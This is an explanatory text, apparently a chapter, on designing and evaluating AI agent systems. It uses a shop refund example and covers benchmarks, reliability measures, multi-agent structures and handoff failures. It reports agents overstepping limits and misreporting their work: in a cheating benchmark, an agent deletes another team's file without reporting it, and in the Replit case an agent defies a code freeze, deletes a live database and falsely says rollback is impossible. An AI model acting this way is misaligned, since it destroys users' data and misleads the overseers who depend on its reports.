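Designers can also make actions reversible. A delete tool can mark records as deleted and erase them 30 days later. A payment tool can hold refunds for an hour before sending them, which would give the read-back on order 4417 time to catch the error. Once the €84 has reached the customer, the shop has to ask for €60 back, and the customer may refuse. Any undo function needs testing before someone depends on it. It also needs credentials that the agent doesn't have, because an agent that can delete both the data and the backups can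 make the deletion permanent.

### Benchmark scores in 2026

Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In June 2024 the company Sierra released τ-bench, an influential benchmark for customer service in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Its retail part resembles the lamp shop. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, that part has 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change data.

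Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which followed in March 2026, adds a bank with 698 internal documents. To handle a disputed payment, an agent may have to find the right policy, then block the customer's card, register the dispute and credit the money provisionally, all in the correct order. Sierra scores the final database, not how convincing the conversation sounds. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the banking tasks. Given the exact documents it needed, it still completed only 40%, so finding the policy was only part of the problem. In a later update that discusses Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra put the remaining room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%, though stronger models have appeared since.

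The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard began by testing only whether a model calls functions correctly. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, note that even judging whether a call is valid is difficult. The current fourth version gives 40% of its weight to agent tasks involving web search and memory, and 30% to exchanges over several turns. Another 10% goes to cases in which the model should recognize that none of the available functions fits. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *BFCL* page listed 56 models, with scores from 7.2 to 77.5. The top score dates from April, and its entry doesn't record the harness, so it is hard to know how much of the score is due to the model.

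In CRM-Agent-Bench, first-round success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, and the top eight systems were within three points of one another. Success rates were much lower in customer support, where the sixteen systems averaged 56% and the best reached 68%. Price was a poor predictor of performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $16 for the whole test, while Claude Opus 5 cost $191 and scored slightly lower.

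These figures probably make the agents look a little better than they are. Only 200 of the 555 tasks include a check on the final records, and each check covers only a specified list of records. An agent could change the address of a customer who isn't on the list and still pass. The sixteen systems also don't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

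A shop handles the same kind of complaint many times, so an agent that can issue a correct refund isn't enough. The shop needs one that does so every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that $k$ separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has succeeded in $c$ out of $n$ attempts at one task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

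the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. With three successes in four attempts, the estimate for one attempt is 75%. For two attempts it is 50%, because three of the six possible pairs avoid the failure. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It rises as $k$ grows, while pass^k falls. Pass@k suits work such as writing code, where tests can pick out the one good attempt. It doesn't suit refunds, since every attempt moves money.

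Agents with the same average score can differ in pass^k. An agent that always succeeds on 85% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^3 of 85%, while one with an 85% chance of success on every task has a pass^3 of $0.85^3$, or 61%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash falls between these extremes. It averaged 85.5% over three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench and succeeded all three times on 434 of the 555 tasks, or 78.2%. If every task had carried the same risk of failure, it would have succeeded all three times on about 63%. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which a developer can find and send to a person. Some randomness remains. It passed 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks changed between success and failure, which the totals don't show.

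### Agents that cheat

An agent can also reach the required result in a way its user would reject. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

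In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A read-back of the free space would have passed, so the harness would also have had to check that the other team's files were still there to catch the deletion.

The uncertainty ranges are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself. Neither concern could account for a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%.

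Gemini 3.8 Flash thus came first in CRM-Agent-Bench and last in Gray Swan's test. The tests use different tasks and count different things, so the results are compatible. A company that chose the model based only on its task scores would miss its tendency to cheat.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin was trying it out. Lemkin, the founder of an online community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The database contained the names of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

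The chain first failed at the context. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and had repeated it several times. The model received these instructions as text and could still produce a forbidden call. Limits on the agent's access should have been the next safeguard. The agent was working on the development version of the software, but it could also change the production database, which held the live data. It issued a destructive command without asking, and the command ran.

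An agent's reports of failure need checking as much as its reports of success. The agent afterwards told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work. If he had relied on the agent's message, he might have given up on data that still existed.

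The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. People quoted this widely, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible explanation, which may not be the true one. The model's inputs and the commands that ran would be better evidence.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced changes within days. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, so that an agent working on one could not damage the other. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the live code, as Fortune (2025) reports. That mode would enforce a code freeze instead of relying on the agent to obey it. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause, according to NDTV.

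Users have reported many other destructive actions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and a language model classified 622 of them as involving destructive actions. It rates 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a session where nothing went wrong, so the collection can't show how common destructive actions are.

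## Choosing between one agent and several

The lamp shop uses four agents for its refunds: an orchestrator and three subagents for orders, policy and payments. One agent with the same tools could do the work under the same checks on amounts and payments. Whether the extra agents are worth having depends on how the parts of the task fit together and how much information gets lost between contexts.

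### Five structures

Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four kinds of team. For a refund, the five structures would look like this:

| Structure | What each agent sees | How the answers come together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The customer's message, the order, the policy and every earlier result | Everything is already in one history |
| Independent parallel agents | The task and its own work, nothing from the others | A program or a model collects the finished answers |
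| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator sees the customer's message and the subagents' answers; a subagent sees its assignment and its own work | The orchestrator combines the answers and can send work back |
| Peers | Its own work and any messages from the others | The agents discuss the answer until they agree or vote |
| Mixture | The same as with an orchestrator, plus messages between subagents | The orchestrator combines the answers |

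The result from independent agents depends heavily on how the collector combines their answers. If three agents work out the refund for order 4417 and get €24, €24 and €84, a majority vote gives the right amount. Kim and colleagues used a collector that only joins the answers together without comparing them, so their independent agents probably did worse than they would have with voting.

In a group of peers, no agent is in charge. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes a group in which agents built on different companies' models chose their own research directions and wrote a shared scientific literature. They obtained new results on five mathematical problems. The drawback is that the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of peers. Four peers form 6 pairs and ten form 45, while an orchestrator with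 ten subagents has only ten connections to manage.

In a mixed design, the policy subagent can query the order subagent about which item broke without going through the orchestrator. This saves a step, but the exchange is then missing from the orchestrator's context, so an inspector has to find it in the two subagents' traces.

### Reasons to divide the work

The simplest reason to use several agents is speed. If the shop wants to know whether a batch of bulbs was faulty, three subagents can search three suppliers' records at once. If each search takes ten minutes, all three finish in ten minutes instead of thirty, though combining the findings takes extra time. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents for tasks that involve exploring ten or more files or at least three independent pieces of work. It advises against them when two agents would edit the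 same file, or when each step needs the full output of the one before.

Separate contexts also keep bulky material out of the main conversation. A subagent can read forty supplier reports and return a half-page summary, so the orchestrator's context grows by only half a page.

Agents can have different permissions, too. The shop can give the order subagent a read-only tool and allow only the payment subagent to use `issue_refund`. If the order subagent makes a mistake, it can't issue a refund itself, but it can still pass on the wrong list of damaged items.

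A second agent can also check the first. A reviewer with a fresh context doesn't inherit the assumptions that built up in the original conversation, but it needs the original evidence, not just a summary. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) warn in *The New Science of Managing Agents* that agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes and to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong. For the refund amount, a price check in code is more independent than another copy of the model.

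### What the division costs

Suppose one agent handles a refund in four requests to the model. It looks up the order, reads the policy, issues the refund and writes to the customer. Its context starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 300 after each request, so the four requests carry 2,000 + 2,300 + 2,600 + 2,900 = 9,800 tokens.

In the four-agent version, the orchestrator has fewer tool descriptions and starts at 1,500 tokens. Its four requests, one for each assignment and one for the closing message, carry 7,800 tokens in total. Each subagent starts at 1,000 tokens, and its two requests, one to call its tool and one to report back, carry 2,300 in total. Together, the four agents use 7,800 + 3 × 2,300 = 14,700 tokens, or 50% more.

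The delay grows faster than the token count. The four-agent version makes ten requests instead of four. None of them can run in parallel, because the payment depends on the policy decision and the policy decision depends on the order. At three seconds per request, the customer waits 30 seconds instead of 12.

The multi-agent design also involves three assignments and three answers. In each of these six messages, a model rewrites information for a reader that can't see the original. Several of the messages have to preserve the detail that only the bulbs broke. With one agent, the customer's own words are still in the context when the model writes the payment call.

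### A comparison of 260 configurations

In many comparisons of one agent with several, the team gets more computing time or better instructions, so it is hard to tell what the structure contributed. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT kept the tools, instructions and total token budget the same for every structure. They tested nine models in all five structures on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations.

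The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much two of the team structures changed it. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Common workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
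| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Peers did best on web research (+9.2%) and workplace tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all benchmarks and team structures was −0.3%, but individual results varied enormously.

The traces suggest why the results for financial analysis and planning differed so much. In one planning task, crafting a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall in three turns. Under an orchestrator, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent was needed, and the messages among them used up tokens that could have gone into planning. In financial analysis, the agents could examine news, company filings and business effects separately,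 which gave the orchestrator useful findings to combine.

A refund looks more like the wall than the financial report.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. In this formula, the effect of adding agents shrinks as the single agent gets better, and it reaches zero where

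$$0.040 - 0.236\,P = 0, \qquad P \approx 0.17.$$

Here $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. A value of 0.17 corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that adding agents makes the results worse. A plausible reason is that a good single agent leaves few mistakes for a team to fix, while the coordination overhead remains.

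The threshold is imprecise because the estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 were exactly right, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 estimate is also weaker in a stricter analysis that accounts for results from the same benchmark being related. Still, the 45% rule matched the outcome in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests.

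The table also has exceptions. Single agents scored almost the same on financial analysis and command-line tasks, both well below 45%, yet adding an orchestrator greatly raised the score on financial analysis and lowered it on command-line tasks. On workplace tasks, a team of peers did slightly better than a single agent that already scored 62.9%. A low single-agent score is a reason to test a team, but it isn't enough to predict that the team will do better.

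### Why 87% and 0.373 can both be true

The formula correctly predicted the best of the five structures for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back from the fitting, compared with 20% for random choice. But the formula's cross-validated R² is only 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates in data not used to fit it.

These figures measure different things. Suppose the formula predicts success rates of 50%, 45% and 40% for three structures, and the real rates are 30%, 25% and 20%. The formula identifies the best structure but overestimates every rate by 20 percentage points. A shop could use such a formula to rank its options but not to promise customers a success rate.

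Even the ranking has been tested only on held-back configurations from the same six benchmarks. Predicting scores on a benchmark left out entirely proved difficult. The measures of coordination also add little. A simpler formula using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360.

### What "error amplification" measures

The paper reports trace-level error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for mixtures and 4.4 for an orchestrator with subagents, compared with 1 for a single agent. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so a team that failed every time would have only 1.9 times that failure rate. The factor of 17.2 therefore can't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often.

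Kim and colleagues use a separate task-level factor for failed tasks:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{team's failure rate}}{\text{single agent's failure rate}}.$$

Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, so their factor is 63.0 / 53.4, or about 1.18. This is within the paper's range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure.

The trace-level factor is meant to capture "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures", estimated from the tokens in the traces. The main text gives no formula for it. The factor doesn't measure the probability that a mistake spreads or the number of agents it reaches, so multiplying another system's error rate by 17.2 isn't valid. The analysis uses one value per structure across all six benchmarks. Once the analysis accounted for the other measures, the factor had no significant effect of its own on success.

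The definition is also hard to reconcile with the highest factor, 17.2, which is for independent agents. These agents don't communicate, and the paper records no coordination failures for them.

The paper's figures on factual errors are easier to interpret. Teams in which an orchestrator or peers checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Orchestrators also reduced cases in which an agent overlooked something already established, from 15.8–25.2% for single agents to 8.3%. So although a handoff can lose details, an orchestrator that compares several answers can recover some of them. Like the amplification factors, these results support the conclusion that unchecked parallel work is risky, but the difference they show is much smaller than seventeenfold.

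### Small budgets and older models

All the structures had the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, or about 670 tokens per turn. With an orchestrator, the average was 27.7 turns of about 170 tokens each, and a mixture averaged 44.3 turns of about 110 tokens each. The comparison therefore shows how well a team uses a small, fixed budget, but not whether a company willing to pay for more tokens would get a better answer.

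The strongest models in the comparison were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models could shift the results either way. They succeed more often alone, which leaves a team less room to improve on them, but they may also write better assignments and notice more of one another's mistakes. Kim and colleagues didn't adapt their instructions to each model. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each, so individual results on those tests could easily be off by many points.

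In all three model families, strong subagents with a weaker orchestrator did better on the web research test than weak subagents with a stronger orchestrator. This result can help in deciding where to spend money within a team of agents.

### The case for fewer agents

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Building agents* advised companies to consider merging many of their subagents into one main agent. Anthropic's engineers had seen businesses give each department its own subagent and put an orchestrator on top, so the system resembled the organisation chart. Details got lost between agents, departments added conflicting instructions, and each department tested its own part without anyone testing the whole system.

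The suggested alternative is one agent that loads tool definitions and skills (sets of instructions for particular kinds of work) only when it needs them. This keeps its context from filling with instructions, which removes one of the main reasons for splitting the work. The agent also sees the results of all earlier steps and can connect them. According to Anthropic, this design often gave better results than subagents in its comparisons at several companies, frequently at lower cost. One customer's single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system.

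Shopping, for example, suits one agent. The cart, the budget, the customer's preferences and the state of the order all belong to the same conversation, as 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026) explains in its account of Anthropic's design for retailers. Splitting the conversation among several agents would mean handing that information over repeatedly.

The evidence for this advice is limited. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and the article also promotes the company's own migration tools. In *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, Cornelißen (2026) also points out this promotion, but reports that in early October the testing company Vals AI found that teams of agents produced hardly any better results at much higher cost.

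Folding can also break things. Cornelißen describes a customer-support agent from Anthropic's article that became faster after the change but answered a question about a delivery date itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist. The old structure had forced that check, but the new one let the model skip it.

### The case for organised teams

Lattimer and colleagues reached a more favourable view of teams by studying much harder work. They propose a field called Agent Management Science, which would study how to organise and oversee agents, starting from research on managing people. As a test, they gave 23 of the hardest research-level mathematics problems in the ArXivMath set to GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four 57%, and a phased organisation 78%.

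In the phased organisation, agents first explore alternative approaches, and a team then checks each promising answer. This is meant to avoid what the researchers call an idea basin, in which a system gets stuck on one line of reasoning. Agents that talk from the start are especially prone to this because they tend to converge too early, but agents that never talk can't build on one another's discoveries. Separating exploration from checking gives some of the benefits of both independence and communication.

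The percentages come from only 23 problems, with 8, 13 and 18 solved, so the phased organisation solved five more than the team of four. They also don't show how many tokens each system used, and a structure that explores many alternatives and checks each one could well use more.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) addresses the same problem of idea basins in research agents. Its method periodically splits an agent into parallel copies that keep the files produced so far but start with an empty conversation. After a set time, the work continues from the copy with the highest score. Across 13 long research and engineering tasks, this scored 66.0% higher than one continuous run and 44.4% higher than the best of several separate runs, for the same amount of computing. The copies have no special roles, but each gets a fresh context, which suggests that part of a team's advantage comes from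 forgetting unproductive reasoning.

Communication between agents can also help. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents without fixed roles share notes through a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved up to four times as many tasks as the same number of agents working independently, though even the best result was only about 8% of the tasks. In another test, four agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best single agent and 2,461 for the best human solution. Park and colleagues add that independent agents may do better when computing is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

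A system can pick the best of many attempts when it has a way to measure them, which explains much of the apparent disagreement. Fork-and-Flush had scores, and the digit program has a size in bytes. A computer-checked proof, like the one that a team of 1,000 agents reproduced, is either valid or not, but a refund has no such measure. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work with fresh contexts, and mentions the research frontier as a place to use them.

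The two sides also agree that no single structure is best. In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which arrangement did better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 points.

Designers may soon make fewer of these choices themselves. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to need careful designs for groups of agents, but now thinks AI can learn to organise work too. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) describes an early version in which one member of a team reviews earlier collaborations and rewrites the team's strategy. This could produce better teams than a person would design. But the structure can also change between runs, so a company that has to explain a wrong payment needs a record of the structure used in that run.

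### Six questions for the refund system

The following questions start with the cheapest design and add agents only where there is a reason to.

1. Which steps need a language model at all? Understanding the customer's message does. Looking up prices, adding them and comparing the total with the payment don't, so ordinary code should do them.

2. How well does one agent do on real cases? The shop can start with about ten past complaints whose correct outcome it knows, the number that Anthropic suggests according to Cornelißen. It should run each one several times, since in one of Anthropic's examples a new fault appeared in only one of two runs. If the agent gets nearly all of them right, a team has little left to improve. If it fails often, the shop should first find out whether better tool descriptions or policy documents would fix the problem.

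3. Can the parts run without one another's results? For a refund they can't. The agent has to know what broke before it can apply the policy, and it has to apply the policy before it can pay. Three specialists would mostly wait for one another.

4. Does the work overload one context? A refund that needs three tools and under 3,000 tokens of context doesn't. If the shop's assistant later handles deliveries, warranties and suppliers as well, it can load those tools and instructions when needed, and split off a subagent if tests show that the agent still picks the wrong ones.

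5. Does any step need separate permissions or an independent check? The payment does, because it is hard to reverse. This doesn't necessarily call for another agent, since code can calculate the amount and a person can approve unusual cases. If customers send photos, a second agent could judge which items are broken, provided that it receives the photos and the customer's own words and not the first agent's summary.

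6. Does the team beat the single agent at the same cost? The shop should compare finished refunds, not each agent's part, and include the tokens and the waiting time. It should also look at which cases changed from right to wrong, because an unchanged average can hide a new way of overpaying.

For order 4417, the answers point to one agent with three tools instead of an orchestrator and three subagents. The shop can merge the order subagent into the orchestrator first and the policy subagent second, rerunning the test cases each time. The second merge could lead to another error like the delivery-date failure, because an agent that no longer has to ask a policy specialist may answer from memory unless the harness does the policy lookup.

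The answers are different for the investigation into the faulty batch of bulbs. The suppliers' records are long and separate, the search requires no payments, and a person can check the findings against the documents, so an orchestrator with three subagents is a sensible design to test.

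## Handing over work and coordinating agents

The lamp shop's system now has four agents, so every complaint goes through several handoffs. In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another along with some information. If that information is missing a detail, the receiving agent can do its part correctly and still refund €84 instead of €24.

### How a summary can cause the wrong refund

Here is one way the refund for order 4417 could have gone wrong:

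| Step | What the text states |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | The bulbs arrived broken and the lamp is fine |
| Orchestrator's question to the policy subagent | Order 4417 arrived broken |
| Policy subagent's answer | The shop refunds the full price of goods that arrive broken |
| Orchestrator's assignment to the payment subagent | Order 4417, total €84, arrived broken and qualifies for a full refund |
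| Payment subagent's tool call | Refund €84 |

The mistake is in the second row. The policy subagent answered correctly for an order in which everything broke, and the payment subagent followed a clear assignment. Asking the payment subagent to check its work wouldn't help much, because the policy answer seems to confirm the assignment even though both depend on the same faulty summary.

The summary is partly true, since part of the order did arrive broken. The orchestrator wrote it before anyone had worked out an amount, when the lamp's condition could easily have seemed irrelevant.

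### What a sound handoff contains

A better assignment to the payment subagent might look like this:

```json
{
  "goal": "Refund the customer for the items in order 4417 that arrived broken",
  "limits": ["Refund only the broken items", "Make one payment"],
  "evidence": [
    {"fact": "The bulbs are broken and the lamp is fine",
     "source": "customer message 1",
     "quote": "the bulbs arrived broken, the lamp is fine"},
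    {"fact": "The bulbs cost EUR 24.00",
     "source": "order database, read at 10:04"}
  ],
  "unknown": ["Whether the customer has a photo of the damage"],
  "done_when": "The payment company's records show one refund of EUR 24.00"
}
```

The goal describes the result the customer should get. An instruction such as "issue the refund" gives only the next action, so the subagent has nothing to check the amount against.

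An orchestrator has to pass on a task's limits with every part it hands over, because a subagent can't respect limits it hasn't seen. Well-behaved models aren't enough. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 tasks, teams of agents behaved less ethically than a single model with the same training.

The evidence includes its source so that the subagent, or a person, can go back to the original. The harness can also check the quotation by searching the customer's message for those exact words. This search catches an invented quotation, but not one that leaves out the half about the lamp.

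Listing what is unknown keeps the next agent from treating a guess as a fact. The list is only useful if the subagent can act on it, so the harness should let the subagent return a question instead of a result. The last field gives a test for completion that doesn't depend on the subagent's closing message.

This assignment takes perhaps 200 tokens, compared with about 25 for a one-line version. Three such handoffs would add around 500 tokens to a refund that already uses 14,700, plus some more because later requests repeat the text. The harness can reject an assignment with a missing field, but it can't check whether an orchestrator that wrote "none" under `unknown` had looked for gaps.

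### A catalogue of failures in teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. To build it, six experts read about 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and named the failures as they found them instead of starting from a fixed list. The researchers then applied MAST to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building and running teams of agents.

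The table uses the figures in the latest version of the paper.

| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
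| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of the recorded failures. Repeated steps account for 15.7% of those failures, which does not mean that agents repeated steps in 15.7% of runs.

In one trace, a supervisor agent had to log in to a service through an agent that handled phone functions. The phone agent had the documentation on the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as a result. In MAST, this could count as the phone agent withholding information or as the supervisor failing to ask for clarification.

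A user asked ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, for a word game that picks a new word each day without a fixed word list. ChatDev disobeyed this requirement and wrote a program with a fixed list. It also produced a chess program that passed review because the code compiled. The program had not been tested against the rules of chess and was unusable, which MAST classifies as incomplete verification.

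The order 4417 error involved more than one failure mode. The orchestrator left out a crucial fact, the payment subagent didn't ask which items were broken, and nothing checked the amount. Fixing any one of these could have prevented the wrong payment.

Several failure modes can also occur with a single agent, which can repeat a step, or reason that only the bulbs qualify and then request €84. For the catalogue, Cemri and colleagues didn't run a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the shares don't show how many failures came from using several agents.

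### How reliable the labels are

Three annotators labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and refined the definitions between rounds. In the final rounds their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people look for withheld information in 100 traces, and each finds it in 10. By chance alone they would agree on about 82 traces, mostly because both would usually answer "no". If they actually agree on 98, kappa is (0.98 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.89.

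OpenAI's o1, a language model, produced most of the labels in the dataset, so that high figure doesn't apply to them. The model's agreement with human labels was a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had found, and about one in six of the failures it reported was a false alarm. The order of the large groups is probably reliable, but a difference as small as 2.2% versus 1.9% isn't meaningful.

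### What better designs achieved

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev. In some traces, the agent playing chief product officer ended discussions without the chief executive's agreement. The researchers rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior agent could end a conversation, and success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. Success reached 40.6% with a different structure, in which work returned for revision until the agent playing chief technology officer accepted it.

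These percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks out of 32, so the larger improvement is five tasks. On a standard coding test where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the new structure added only about two percentage points.

Adding roles didn't always help either. On school mathematics problems with GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a checking step raised the score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. With the later GPT-4o, the two changes worked about equally well.

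### Which findings have aged

The traces come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models that are far behind current ones. One of the paper's comparisons covers two open models in two frameworks, with 100 traces for each combination. It helps separate failures that depend on the model from those that depend on the framework.

| Failure | CodeLlama in ChatDev | Qwen2.5-Coder in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT | Qwen2.5-Coder in MetaGPT |
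|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting the conversation | 50 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Losing the conversation history | 46 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Not recognising that the task is finished | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Incomplete or missing checks | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |

Replacing CodeLlama with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder nearly eliminated restarts and lost history in both frameworks, so the shares for these failures are probably the most outdated. But Qwen2.5-Coder still failed to recognise the end of the task in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs, compared with three in MetaGPT. Much of that problem came from how ChatDev was built, so a better model won't necessarily fix it.

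Newer small models still have trouble in teams. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents long tasks in an online role-playing game, where each agent had different abilities and couldn't see the others' internal states. The best of four models completed 52.0% of the tasks; the others included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. The failures again included communication breakdowns, confused roles and plans the team didn't follow.

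None of the four was a leading model. An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 ran the team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Martin and his co-authors describe how those agents coordinated through a shared database. Large teams can therefore coordinate their work, at least when software can check the result.

### Problems that developers report

Developers' complaints also reveal failures. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Rehman, Kashif and colleagues collected 22,848 closed issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 21 GitHub projects. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and a manual review reduced these to 944.

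Problems with orchestration and execution made up 22.0% of the 944 issues, followed by memory and state at 14.7% and feature requests at 13.2%. Within orchestration and execution, the most common problems were with coordination and handoffs (62 issues), followed by the order of execution (40).

Many of the reports describe ordinary software faults. In one system, the second agent often couldn't read what the first had stored. In another, the chain stopped after the first agent. A manager agent sent structured data to a tool that expected plain text. Better wording in the handoff wouldn't have fixed any of these faults, because the receiving agent didn't get the information or didn't run.

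One report more closely resembles the case of order 4417. A developer had specified a web domain, but the agents kept using `example.com`. The requirement didn't carry through to the agents doing the work.

In the issues Rehman and colleagues collected, the most common causes were problems with the workflow, tool integration and memory, and the most common fix was to improve the workflow. This supports Cemri and colleagues' emphasis on design, though the issues were all created before mid-November 2025.

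The selection of issues also raises doubts. In a trial on 500 random issues, two researchers judged 102 to be about multi-agent systems. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 4,660 such issues, almost five times the final 944, so the final selection was either much stricter or missed many relevant issues. Developers also report only the failures they notice. They are likely to notice when a chain stops, but may never report an incorrect refund of €84 that comes with a polite closing message.

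### Searching for software flaws together

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which teams of its Claude models worked together on several kinds of tasks. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them had the same instructions and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, independent agents searched sections of code that Anthropic assigned to them.

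| | Independent agents | Coordinating team |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Search area | Assigned core code | Anywhere in the projects |

These figures are for Claude Mythos Preview. The team found almost 13 times as many flaws, but it used about four times as many tokens and could search more widely. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

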